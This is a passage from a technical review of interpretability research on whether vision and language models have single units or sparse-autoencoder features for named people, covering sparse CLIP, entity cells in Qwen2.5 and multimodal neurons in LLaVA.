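Even then, CLIP's two concepts of Anna could be related. Many of the one-sided features had directions almost perpendicular to those that separate pictures from captions (the modality gap described earlier), so a picture feature and a caption feature can point in similar directions. To find such pairs, Papadimitriou and colleagues measure how strongly two features are active together on matching pictures and captions, then multiply this by the cosine between their directions. A high score for Anna's two features would mean that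 they help CLIP match her face with her name, although neither responds to both.

Their results on repeatability cast more doubt on claims about single people. They trained five SAEs on the same vectors from the model SigLIP 2, each with 4,096 features and a different random start, and paired up the most similar features. The average similarity was only 0.16, but it was 0.92 for the 512 most active features, which accounted for about 99% of all feature activity. A feature for one person is active on very few pictures, so it is most likely one of the other features, which varied between SAEs. Another SAE trained on the same model might well have no similar feature.

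### Training CLIP to be sparse

Qin and colleagues added a ReLU after the last step of both CLIP encoders, so that no entry in the final vectors can be negative. They also lengthened these vectors, from 768 entries to 55,296 in the full-sized models. Each entry is an ordinary unit, and it is also a feature because the model scores a picture against a caption by comparing their vectors entry by entry.

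The ReLU makes the vectors sparse without any penalty for activity. Because it leaves no negative entries, the lowest possible cosine between a picture and a caption is 0, which occurs only when they share no active features. The contrastive loss is lower when wrong pairs have low scores, so training pushes unrelated pictures and captions towards separate sets of features. Qin and colleagues cite an earlier proof that contrastive learning with non-negative vectors is equivalent to non-negative matrix factorisation, an older method of breaking data into parts that add together without cancelling.

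The same loss encourages features to respond to both pictures and words. The numerator of the cosine similarity sums, over all features, the picture's activation times the caption's. A Beckham feature that responded to photographs but never to captions would add nothing to this sum, and it would lower the similarity by making the picture's vector longer. Using the same modality score as Papadimitriou and colleagues, Qin and colleagues found that most features in their model respond to both. Ordinary CLIP also matches faces with typed names, but in the sparse model the match has to come from individual features.

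In small trial runs on 15 million pairs, the ReLU alone reduced accuracy, and extra entries helped only in combination with it. Adding a penalty on activity, or keeping only the 512 strongest entries, made the vectors sparse from the start of training. These models classified pictures much less well than those with a ReLU, whose vectors became sparse gradually.

For the main experiment, the researchers trained large vision transformers on 2.2 billion image-text pairs for about six passes through the data. They controlled sparsity by setting a minimum for the temperature τ in CLIP's loss, which limits how far the model can sharpen its similarity scores. On an average input, about 365 features (0.66%) are active in the model called Sparse and about 260 (0.47%) in Sparse+. The table compares both with an ordinary dense model.

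| Test | Dense | Sparse | Sparse+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, average of six datasets | 75.1% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet alone | 78.0% | 77.1% | 77.0% |
| Fine-grained classification, average of six datasets | 80.4% | 81.0% | 79.9% |
| Classifying objects inside marked boxes | 53.3% | 55.5% | 56.0% |
| Finding the picture for a caption | 45.5% | 43.7% | 41.8% |
| Finding the caption for a picture | 62.7% | 59.9% | 57.0% |

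Sparsity barely hurt classification, but it lowered scores by up to 5.7 percentage points in retrieval, where the model has to find the one right picture or caption in a large set. The sparser model lost more. Qin and colleagues suspect that sparse vectors mostly represent the main subject of a picture, while the captions in this test usually mention several. A photograph of two celebrities might cause the same difficulty. They also caution that the larger final layer adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters, which may explain the gains elsewhere better than sparsity does.

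Giving a separate feature to each of the 746 celebrities that RN50x4 must recognise would use only 1.3% of this model's 55,296 features, so the counting argument against one unit per person is much weaker here.

### From "goatee" to David Beckham

Qin and colleagues named the features of Sparse+ by looking at the words and pictures that activated each one most. They ran 98,619 words through the text encoder and 80,000 random pictures from the training data through the image encoder. The words were the first word of every set of synonyms in WordNet, a large lexical database, and the 20,000 most common English words. For most features, the top words matched the top pictures. The top pictures for the "dog" and "cat" features included photographs, logos and written text.

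They then repeated the analysis on versions of the model saved after 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of training. After 1%, or about 130 million image-text pairs, most features already responded to both pictures and words, but what a feature responded to could still change completely as training continued.

Feature 40397 began as a feature for goatees, or for beards more generally. In the middle of training, it became a feature for the actor Ryan Gosling, and by the end it was the David Beckham feature. As it shifted from Gosling to Beckham, a different feature became the Gosling feature. Feature 38195 at first responded to a group of sports pictures but not to words. It then narrowed to soccer, and ended up responding to Lionel Messi in both pictures and text.

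Messi's feature looks like a category that gradually narrowed to its best-known member. The step from goatees to Gosling could be similar, if the model first used facial hair to tell men apart and later used something more specific. But Beckham is not a special case of Gosling, so narrowing can't explain the change from Gosling to Beckham. Qin and colleagues leave open whether such changes reflect growing knowledge or noise. Training the same model again from a different random start would help test this. If Beckham got his own feature both times, even through different intermediate steps, his place in the data would be the more likely cause. Chance would be more likely if the feature came to represent some other bearded celebrity instead.

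The replacement also shows that a unit isn't permanently tied to a person. If a researcher had correctly labelled feature 40397 as Gosling halfway through training, the label would have been wrong for the finished model. Something similar may happen when researchers adapt a finished model to a new task. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, trained an SAE on an ordinary CLIP model and applied it to the same model after further training on ImageNet. The pictures activated only 19% of the features they had activated before, and the SAE's reconstructions were worse than always guessing zero. The model hadn't necessarily lost 81% of its concepts, because they may have moved to directions that the old SAE doesn't cover.

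### What "exclusive" rests on

Qin and colleagues call the Beckham feature exclusive based on its top words and pictures. They don't report how it responds across its whole range, how many photographs of Beckham activate it, or how it responds to lookalikes and to people connected with him, such as his wife, Victoria. The Trump neuron would also look exclusive if we saw only the few inputs that activate it most.

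The tests could easily miss a second person who activates the feature. A list of dictionary words and common English words probably includes few living people, so the feature could respond to many names that nobody tried. The pictures are a better check because they come from the training data, but there are only 80,000. If the feature also responded to someone who appears in 1 of 100,000 pictures, the sample would have a 45% chance of not including that person.

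A feature's top word may not match all the pictures it responds to. Another feature in the same model, 10884, began as a feature for eye make-up. Its top word at the end of training was "conjunctivitis", but it still responded to some pictures of make-up. The word "gosling" can be a surname or mean a young goose, so the label for the middle stage of feature 40397 depends on what the pictures showed.

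Even a correct label doesn't show which part of a photograph activates a feature. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, point out that a "dog" feature in an SAE might combine evidence from the whole animal or respond mainly to fur. To tell these cases apart, they cut two overlapping crops from a picture, shifted by a single patch, and compare where the feature is active in the area both crops share. Features for local details stay active in the same places, while the active locations of features that depend on the wider scene move around. It would be useful to know how much a feature that started out as a goatee feature still depends on the beard.

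### Does a feature of one's own mean local storage?

An average input activates about 260 features in Sparse+. A photograph of Beckham probably activates features for footballers, men, beards and the background as well as the one for Beckham himself. This is a sparse code in which one unit happens to be very specific, and the other features the photograph activates may also carry enough information to identify him.

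The finding also doesn't show how ordinary CLIP stores Beckham. Qin and colleagues trained their model to have non-negative vectors with tens of thousands of entries, and they say that insights from it do not directly transfer to dense models. Sparse CLIP shows that a model can have a unit just for Beckham and still classify pictures about as well as the dense model, but not that a model whose vectors have 768 entries has such a unit.

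Applying an SAE to ordinary CLIP avoids this problem, but the result then depends on the size of the dictionary. In Claude 3 Sonnet, *Scaling Monosemanticity* measured how often 100 to 200 chemical elements, cities, animals and foods each appear in text, and checked which of them had a feature. A concept had a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of working features. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. With the remaining 12 million, a concept needed to occur about once in 12 million tokens to have that chance. For something that occurs once in a billion tokens, a dictionary would need roughly a billion working features.

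The researcher therefore partly decides who gets a feature. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. The model can represent the others by combining broader features, just as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. If a person has no feature, we can't conclude that the model has no concept of that person, or that it stores that person differently from people who have one. *Scaling Monosemanticity* did not measure this for people. About 48,000 of Sparse+'s features were active on a large sample of pictures, so if a similar rule held for it, a person would need to appear in roughly 1 of 50,000 training pairs to have a feature.

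Larger dictionaries also divide features found in smaller ones, which researchers call feature splitting. The smallest dictionary for Claude had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. Goh and colleagues looked for a San Francisco neuron in CLIP and did not find one, whereas an SAE can give several candidates for the San Francisco feature. Features for people could split in the same way. A small dictionary might have one feature for footballers, a larger one a feature for Beckham, and a still larger one separate features for Beckham on the pitch, in advertisements and with his family. Only the middle dictionary would seem to contain a Beckham cell, though none of the three would be wrong.

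Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that there is probably no right dictionary size at which the features match the units the model really uses. By combining features from SAEs of different sizes, they showed that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete. They then trained a second SAE on the directions of the first one's features, and found that features from a large dictionary often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one. In the example above, Anna's direction (0.6, 0.8) would break down into 0.6 times Ben's direction plus 0.8 times Clara's. They recommend either looking for other ways to find basic units or choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

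Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, do without the larger dictionary. They rotate the space of a model's final vectors so that each picture's vector has most of its length in a few coordinates, then name each coordinate after the word whose text vector is closest. One coordinate was named "lure", and the pictures that activated it most showed fishing. In a user study, participants preferred the resulting descriptions of pictures to those from an SAE. Kubaty and colleagues conclude that concepts in these vectors only seem entangled because researchers use the wrong axes. That may hold for broad concepts, but a rotation can't add coordinates. There are only 512 or 768 of them, too few for each of thousands of celebrities to have its own, so Beckham would probably still be represented by a combination. The same vectors can therefore give a local or a distributed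 description of him, depending on the method.

The philosophy paper *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that SAEs find many of the concepts one would expect in Claude, but points out that a feature need not be a concept. A feature for Beckham might only be a reliable sign that he is in the picture. To find out whether the model uses the feature to represent him, researchers have to change the feature and see how the model's output changes.

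### Steering

Steering means changing a feature's activation and observing what the model does. In the best-known example, Templeton and colleagues fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its highest normal value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. The feature therefore influences what the model writes in a way that fits its label, but the result at such an extreme value is weak evidence of what the feature does at ordinary strength.

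Pach and colleagues steered LLaVA, a language model that receives pictures through CLIP, by putting their SAE between CLIP and the language model and changing one feature at a time. When they gave LLaVA a blank white picture and asked for a short love poem, the poem gradually became one about pencils as they raised the value of the pencil feature. When they set a knife feature to negative values, LLaVA left the knives out of its description of a cutting board but still mentioned the strawberries.

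They also tested 1,000 features by asking LLaVA for a one-word description of the white picture. CLIP's similarity between the answer and the feature's top pictures was 0.212 without steering and 0.259 with it. ImageNet pictures had an average similarity of 0.185 with a random class name and 0.283 with the right one. On a scale where the random name is 0% and the right name is 100%, steering raised the similarity from about 28% to 76%.

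Qin and colleagues connected Sparse+ to the language model Llama 3.1 8B and asked the combined model what was in a picture. By changing the features that respond most to a given word, they could make it describe a dog as a cat or keep the word "password" out of its answer. They did not report changing the Beckham or Messi feature in this way. The obvious experiment would be to set feature 40397 to zero for photographs of Beckham and ask the model who he is.

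The closest evidence comes from their larger test on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. For each picture, they set the features that respond most to the correct label to zero and raised those for another label chosen at random. Changing one or two features was often enough to shift the answer towards the new label, and changing many at high strength produced abnormally long, garbled answers. But the more features they changed, the further the answers moved from the correct label. This suggests that even a model trained to be sparse usually spreads an ordinary category over several features. The test is inconclusive, because the researchers also raised the new label's features, which may have been enough to displace the correct label.

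## Neurons for named people in text-only language models

A language model trained only on text is a useful comparison with CLIP because a unit in it that responds to David Beckham can't depend on his beard, his football shirt or the look of a typical photograph. The unit could still depend on spelling, so the difficult tests of invariance use acronyms, nicknames and other scripts rather than drawings and photographs.

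Earlier researchers had looked for units that store individual facts. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched most directly for units that respond to named people in text-only language models, in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They also looked for units for places and films, so they call these units entity cells, by analogy with the grandmother cell. In one model, reversing the output of a single unit removed most of the model's ability to recall facts about Barack Obama but hardly affected its recall of facts about Donald Trump.

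### Units for single facts

As in a vision transformer, each MLP unit in a language model multiplies a fixed output vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, which here has one running vector per token. Researchers often compare this to memory retrieval, where the input weights determine what activates the unit and the output vector is the content retrieved.

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, tested this idea on BERT, a model that fills in blanks. For a fact such as "The capital of Ireland is Dublin", they blanked out the answer and gave each MLP unit the score

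A = w ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα,

where w is the unit's normal activation, P is the probability of the right answer as a function of that activation, and P′ is its rate of change. The integral adds up the changes in P as the activation rises from zero to w, so A equals P(w) − P(0). This is how much probability the right answer loses when that unit alone is switched off. If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.45 without the unit, the score is 0.15.

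Dai and colleagues gave the name knowledge neurons to units that scored highly for most wordings of a fact. They found about four per fact, mostly in the top layers. Setting these units to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Some of the drop is built into the method, because the units were chosen by a score that already measures each one's effect on that probability. The control, which switched off the units with the highest activations instead, is more informative. It lowered the probability by only 1.5%, so a high activation is poor evidence that a network uses a unit.

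Knowledge neurons are tied to facts rather than to people. For example, three of them are linked to the fact that the footballer Cao Yunding was born in Shanghai. Their average activation was 3.58 for a sentence about his birth there, but −0.31 for a phrase describing him as a midfielder for the club Shanghai Shenhua. Two facts of the same type, such as two facts about capitals, shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for facts of different types. Some of these neurons therefore seem to represent the relation rather than the subject.

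Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. In BERT, it picked out one unit for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Suppressing the plural unit made plural words such as "several" less likely, but it also made "scattered" less likely, which isn't plural but tends to occur before plural nouns. Suppression overturned at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between a grammatical word and an ungrammatical one.

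Niu and colleagues also argue that knowledge should carry over to equivalent statements. They used ROME, a method that edits MLP weights, to make GPT-2 XL give Rome as the capital of Canada. The edited model still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After an edit that made the model recommend a lawyer for a toothache, the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They conclude that MLP units store "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge.

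This is a strong objection to calling the units knowledge, but a weaker one to the claim that information is localised, because grammar and facts could both be concentrated in a few units. The synonym and reversed-statement tests are just as useful for a unit that supposedly represents a person.

### Ranking half a million units

Whereas Dai and colleagues tested different wordings of the same fact, Yona and colleagues paired the same name with different attributes from a list of 100, in prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They recorded the activation of every MLP unit at the last token of the name. The model processes text from left to right, so this is the first token at which it has processed the whole name.

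Some units have high activations for almost any text. To correct for this, the researchers measured each unit's mean μ and standard deviation σ over 399 general prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", and converted every activation a into z = (a − μ)/σ. They then ranked the units by

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z),

where the mean and standard deviation are over the prompts for one name. Suppose one unit has z values of 12 and 10 for two prompts about Trump. Its mean is 11 and its standard deviation 1, so its score is 121. Another has 20 and 8, which gives a higher mean of 14 but a score of only 196/6 ≈ 33. The unit with the highest score is the candidate entity cell.

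The researchers did this for 200 well-known subjects: 48 people (including gods and legendary figures), 82 places, six organisations and 64 others, mostly films and television shows. In Qwen2.5-7B, a 28-layer model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the top unit was in layers 0 to 5 for 198 of the 200. The two exceptions, "Power" and "Saw", are titles that are also ordinary words. Trump's top unit was unit 11948 in layer 1, and Obama's was unit 10941 in layer 2.

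Some unit will always rank first, so finding a top unit for every subject means little by itself. Yona and colleagues also used only two prompts per subject, which they note can make individual results unstable. A unit with z values of 3.00 and 3.02 would score about 900, far above the unit with 12 and 10, just because its two weak responses happened to be nearly equal. But if such coincidences decided most of the rankings, we would expect only about a fifth of the top units to be in the first six layers.

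The score probably favours early layers. In later layers, the vector for "Trump" contains more information from the preceding words, such as "origin" or "role", so activations are likely to vary more between prompts. A unit in layer 15 that responded strongly to Trump, but more strongly in some contexts than others, could score lower than a steadier unit in layer 1. The results therefore show that some units in early layers respond consistently to names, but they do not rule out person neurons in later layers.

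### Does each unit respond to only one name?

The score compares prompts about a name with general text, not with other names, so a unit that responds to every name could rank highly. The published list of top units rules this out because it contains 197 different units for the 200 subjects.

A list of 200 names with 200 different top units can't show that a unit is exclusive to one subject, for the same reason that Földiák gave for brain recordings. Layers 0 to 5 have about 114,000 MLP units. Suppose each of ten million names had a top unit chosen at random from these, so that each unit was the top unit for about 88 names. Two hundred names form 19,900 pairs, and each pair would have a 1 in 114,000 chance of sharing a unit, so the expected number of shared pairs would be only 0.17. We should therefore expect 200 different units even if every unit served dozens of unrelated names. Testing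 a unit on thousands of other names would be much more informative, and it would be easy in a language model.

The three pairs that share a unit are Troy and Helen of Troy, Japan and the Empire of Japan, and Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. Both names in each pair end in the same word. The only other such pair on the list, Mexico and New Mexico, has different units. Some entity cells may therefore respond largely to the last word of a name. Obama's unit needs a control for this, since Michelle Obama's name ends in the same word as her husband's. The Barack Obama unit in CLIP also responds to her, but that can't be because it responds only to the end of a name.

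### Misspellings, acronyms and other scripts

Yona and colleagues repeated the ranking with altered names. Most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama" had the same top unit. "FBI" and the bureau's full name also shared a top unit, as did versions of "Paris" in several languages and scripts.

The results for the FBI and Paris are the most impressive because spelling can't explain them. An acronym shares no words with the full name, and a name in another script shares no letters with the English one. The results also partly pass the synonym test that ROME failed. Goh and colleagues found no such link in CLIP for words in non-Latin scripts.

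However, neither example is a person, and the tests cover only a few subjects. A better test for Obama, as for the Trump neuron in CLIP, would be a description that contains no part of his name, such as "the 44th president".

### Suppressing one unit

To test whether the model uses these units, Yona and colleagues multiplied a unit's activation by a factor α, which they lowered in steps from 1 to −3. They scored recall against a baseline of the model's answers for unfamiliar names, with 1 representing the unaltered model. When they set α to −3 for Obama's unit, recall about Obama fell to 0.123, while recall about Trump was still 0.996.

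Multiplying a unit's activation by α = −3 is a stronger intervention than switching the unit off with α = 0. Suppose the unit normally has an activation of 10 and adds 10w to the residual stream, where w is its output vector. At α = 0 it adds nothing, a change of 10w from normal. At α = −3 it adds −30w, a change of 40w. The model might do well enough without the unit but fail when the unit's contribution is reversed and tripled. A drop in performance at α = 0 would be better evidence that the model needs the unit.

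The researchers then applied the test to all 200 units and classed 131 as "trustworthy", meaning that suppressing the unit caused a substantial loss for the matching subject without destabilising the model. Units for people passed less often (26 of 48, or 54%) than units for other subjects (105 of 152, or 69%). The units that passed include those for Obama, Trump, Abraham Lincoln and Michael Jackson, while those for George Washington, Mark Twain and Muhammad Ali failed. Units for "Paul", "Peter" and "David" also passed, but these names are so common that the units may not represent any individual.

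An "entity-specific" unit can be shared by related entities. The unit for Madrid passed the test for both the city and the football club, so suppressing it damages recall about both. An unrelated control such as Trump would not reveal this overlap. The unit for Troy passed for the city but failed for Helen, as we would expect if it represents the word or the place rather than her.

### Activating one unit

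The reverse experiment asks whether one unit can stand in for a name. The researchers took a question such as "Who is the spouse of Barack Obama?" and replaced the name with "X". At the X, they first inserted an average of the vectors for many subjects, which tells the later layers that X is a subject of some kind but not which one. They then set the activation of Obama's unit to

m + α(v − m),

where v is its value when his name is present and m its value in the average. They tried nine values of α from 1 to 200 and kept the best one for each subject.

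An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens. The 131 trustworthy subjects had two questions each, 262 in all, and the unaltered model answered 109 of these correctly with the name present. On those 109 questions, the results with an X were:

| What the researchers inserted at the X | Correct |
|---|---|
| Average vector only | 1.8% |
| Average vector plus the right subject's unit | 63.3% |
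| Average vector plus another subject's unit | 1.8% |

One unit nearly always worked as well as several. Of the 79 subjects with at least one usable question, 41 passed with a single unit and 42 with the top few units.

The large contrast with the wrong units shows that the right unit conveys something specific about its subject. But the setting is artificial. At α = 200, a unit with a normal value of 10 and an average of 0 would have an activation of 2,000. Choosing the best of nine strengths for each subject also inflates the success rate, as Yona and colleagues acknowledge. They warn that scoring only the first token can reward loose word association. A unit for Paris might make "France" more likely in almost any context, even when it doesn't answer the question.

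### Other models

Yona and colleagues ran the same procedure on seven models from five families. The closest match to Qwen2.5-7B was its instruction-tuned version, in which 123 units passed the suppression test and 190 of the 200 subjects had the same top unit as in Qwen2.5-7B. The two models share most of their training, so this shows that the units persist through further training, but not that a separately trained model would develop them.

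The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B and the four models from other families. For the activation test, the researchers used up to five units per subject and required the answer's probability to reach at least 30% of its normal value and clearly exceed the controls.

| Model | Passed suppression (of 200) | Also passed activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
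| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, 38% of the subjects passed both tests, but in Llama and Mistral only 2.5% did. The top units in the four other families were generally deeper and more spread across layers, and altered names led to the same unit only 30% to 50% of the time. OLMo did best of the four, but suppressing its unit for one subject also damaged recall about the control.

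The seventh model, Qwen3-8B, again had its top units mostly in early layers, and the evidence that the model uses them was weaker. Its results for Obama and Trump were noisy, so the researchers showed London and Paris instead, which separated more clearly. An example chosen for this reason is weak evidence about the model as a whole.

Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data may explain why Qwen2.5 stands out, but they did not test this. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication, so the strongest evidence that single units control recall about a person comes from one research group's work on one model.

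### A store of facts or a recognised name?

If Obama's unit does affect what Qwen2.5 recalls about him, its output vector could contain the facts themselves, such as his wife's name and his birthplace, in a form that later layers only have to read out. Alternatively, the unit could detect a name spread over several tokens and mark it as "Barack Obama", so that later layers can retrieve the facts.

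The unit's location favours the view that it recognises names. Early layers have to combine the pieces of a name before the model can use it. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) that early attention heads in Google's Gemma 2 models merge a name into its last token, and that later heads move the relevant attributes from there to the end of the prompt. Yona and colleagues looked for their units at the name's last token. The results for "FBI" and for Paris in several scripts also fit a unit that recognises different forms of a name. Yona and colleagues favour this reading and compare the units to a vocabulary of entities.

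The activation experiment fits either account. A unit always adds the same vector, scaled by its activation, so something later in the network must select Obama's wife for one question and his birthplace for another. But the vector could still contain both facts, with later attention heads extracting the relevant one. To distinguish the accounts, researchers could activate the unit while blocking the later MLP layers at the position of the name. If the model still answered correctly, the unit's output would have to contain the facts.

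Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, ran a similar experiment on whole layers instead of single units. In their example, Llama-3.1-8B completes the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". They passed the vector for her name through only a few selected layers. In the layers between, they inserted activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need to process Merkel's name in the skipped layers.

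In tests of 2,000 facts in each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the vector for the name was ready by about layer 5 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen3, on average. Getting it ready took about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen3, and for most facts no single layer was enough. This is evidence against a single unit storing the facts by itself, though a single unit could still start the process.

In over 80% of cases, the researchers also found a second, usually deeper set of layers that could produce the same answer. It is unclear whether the models use these backup layers without intervention. If they do, switching off one early unit might have little effect, which would be another reason to treat the results at α = −3 with caution.

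Hochman and colleagues also tried to decode the full name from the vector at each layer on the route to the answer. They succeeded in only 12.9% of cases in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen3, so the models often seem to retrieve a fact without first forming an explicit representation of the person it is about. This is some evidence against the recognition account too. However, the decoding method may have missed representations in a different form, and these are two of the models in which Yona and colleagues found only weak evidence for entity cells.

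A reversed question, like the ones Niu and colleagues used, could test whether Obama's unit responds only to his name. The answer to "Who was the 44th president of the United States?" is Obama, but the question doesn't contain his name, so suppressing a unit that responds only to the name should not affect the answer. If the model stops naming him, the unit must play a wider part in how the model represents him.

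Some abstract ideas seem to involve far more units. In *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, Nordfors (2026) silenced between 40,000 and 53,000 units at a time, about 4% of the total, in a larger Qwen model. When he silenced the set for "tipping point", the model could still name a text's topic but no longer recognised the pattern. Silencing the same number of random units did not have this effect. Very few of the units served only one pattern or topic. Nordfors did not disclose how he chose the units, and a much smaller set might have been enough, so the contrast with the single unit for Obama may be due more to the methods than to the concepts.

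### Whether a name is familiar

A model also has to determine whether it knows anything about a name. Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that signal this, using sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2. They asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A subject counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then scored each feature by

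(share of known subjects that activate it) − (share of unknown subjects that activate it),

and looked for features that scored well on all four types. A feature that is active for 90% of known players and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.8 on players, but if it scores only 0.2 on songs, its overall score is 0.2.

The features that best separated familiar names from unfamiliar ones were in the middle layers. One was active for "LeBron James", San Francisco and *12 Angry Men*, and another for the invented player "Wilson Brown", the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent film *20 Angry Men*. These features indicate whether a name is familiar but, unlike an entity cell, carry almost no information about who the person is.

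Changing the features for known and unknown names affected how the chat version of the model answered. When the researchers strengthened the feature for unknown names, the smaller Gemma model refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions. Strengthening the feature for known names made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise said it didn't know. These interventions were extreme, as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, because the added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream. A gentler test, removing the direction for unknown names from the model's weights, greatly reduced refusals. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) audits the same two features because steering a model with a feature doesn't establish that the model normally relies on it.

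"Michael Joordan" contrasts with the misspellings of Obama, most of which led to his usual unit in Qwen2.5. The results may not conflict, since the models and misspellings differ. A model could also recognise whom a misspelling refers to and still register that the name looks wrong. To test whether familiarity depends on entity cells, researchers could suppress a person's unit and check whether the feature for unknown names becomes active. Both groups studied Llama-3.1-8B, but only five of its entity cells passed both tests, so Qwen2.5 would be the better model to start with.

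## How multimodal language models get from a face to facts about the person

A multimodal language model can take a person's name or photograph as input, and ideally it recalls the same facts from either. A unit that responded to both would resemble the Halle Berry cell more closely than an entity cell in a text-only model, which never receives a face. No published study appears to have reported such a unit for a named person, but researchers have found units that respond to everyday objects in both pictures and words. They have also identified the layers in which a face and a name begin to affect the model's answers.

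### The path from a photograph to an answer

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, describe the three parts that models such as LLaVA have in common. An image encoder, which in LLaVA comes from CLIP, produces a vector for each patch of the picture. A projector converts these vectors into image tokens, which have the same number of entries as the language model's word vectors. The language model then processes the image tokens and the question's tokens as one sequence in its decoder layers.

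A unit in the image encoder can respond both to a person's face and to their name written in the picture, as CLIP's person neurons do, but typed names go only to the decoder. Each unit in the decoder's MLPs has a separate activation for each image token and each word token. A unit for a person named Anna could be active both on the image tokens that cover her face and on the last token of her typed name. Alternatively, attention could first carry information about her to the end of the question, where a unit in a later layer could respond to Anna whether she appeared in the image or in the text.

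### Units that connect pictures with words

In 2023, Schwettmann and colleagues looked for multimodal neurons in a system whose parts had not learned to connect pictures with words. According to *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025), they used a single linear projector to join a language model trained only on text to an image encoder trained without captions. They found units in the deeper layers of the language model that turned visual information into matching words and affected the captions it wrote. Huang, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *MINER*, cite this work as evidence that pictures and words come to match inside the language model rather than in the projector.

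*A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) contrasts two ways of scoring such units. Schwettmann and colleagues used gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a unit's activation changed slightly. Pan and colleagues calculated each unit's direct contribution to a word. When the model chooses its next word, it multiplies the residual stream at the last token by a vector u for every word in its vocabulary, and the highest result wins. If an MLP unit has activation a and output vector w, its contribution to word t is

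s = a (w · uₜ).

If a unit has an activation of 4 and w · u is 0.5 for "church", it contributes 2. A more active unit, at 10, contributes only 0.2 if its product for "church" is 0.02. The score leaves out a unit's influence through later layers, which a gradient would include.

For a photograph of a church in the snow, the top units in LLaVA promoted words such as "church", "Kirche", "religious" and "Bishop". When Pan and colleagues compared five pictures of the same kind of thing in LLaVA, the pictures shared more than 20% of their top 100 units, whereas the overlap was mostly less than 10% with the gradient method. In one example, adding noise to the output weights of the top five units for a noun removed the noun from the caption or made the caption meaningless. Adding the same noise to five random units had no effect.

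These units may be involved more in writing a word than in recognising what is in the picture. The score includes w · uₜ, so a unit that strongly promotes "church" tends to rank highly whenever the model is about to write that word, for whatever reason. Different pictures of churches are therefore also likely to share units. When the researchers edited the units for "cat" to promote "food" instead, LLaVA's caption for a sleeping cat became "a white food in a tree", and a similar model, InstructBLIP, wrote that the food was sleeping. The edit evidently changed the noun but preserved much of the model's information about the cat.

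Their test of specificity has a similar problem. They compared each unit's contribution to related words with its contribution to random words. With ten words in LLaVA, the averages were 2.333 for related words and 0.014 for random ones. But the related words were the ones the unit favoured most, so a large gap was inevitable.

In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) measured responses to image tokens and text tokens separately. They ran 23,000 pictures with detailed descriptions through LLaVA-1.5, whose 32 decoder layers contain 352,256 MLP units. For each unit, they took the 50 examples that activated it most and rescaled its activations to a range of 0 to 10. An example counted as multimodal if at least five image tokens had activations above 2 and at least three text tokens had activations above 3.

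By this standard, 5.5% of the units, or about 19,400, were multimodal in more than 80% of their top examples. Another 5.4% responded as consistently to image tokens alone, and 14.2% to text alone, while 5.7% did not respond clearly to either. Most of the remaining 69% had a mixture of example types. Multimodal units were more common in the later layers, and visual and text units were more common in the early and middle layers.

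One multimodal unit responded to patches that showed doughnuts and to the word "doughnuts", and another to ties in both forms. However, a unit that responded to dogs in pictures and to commas in text would also count as multimodal, because the classification doesn't require the two meanings to match. Xu and colleagues report that the meanings usually matched in the units they inspected. But when they had GPT-4o write explanations and tested how well these predicted the activations, the average correlation for multimodal units was only 0.235. The descriptions also came after the pictures, so attention could already have carried visual information to the word tokens. Researchers would have to present the text without the picture to find out whether a unit responds to the word by itself.

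The method is also poorly suited to finding person neurons, because it requires a unit to respond to at least three text tokens in a description. Yona and colleagues looked for entity cells at the last token of a name. A unit that responded only to that token would fall short if the description mentioned the person once or twice.

### Where a face and a name take effect

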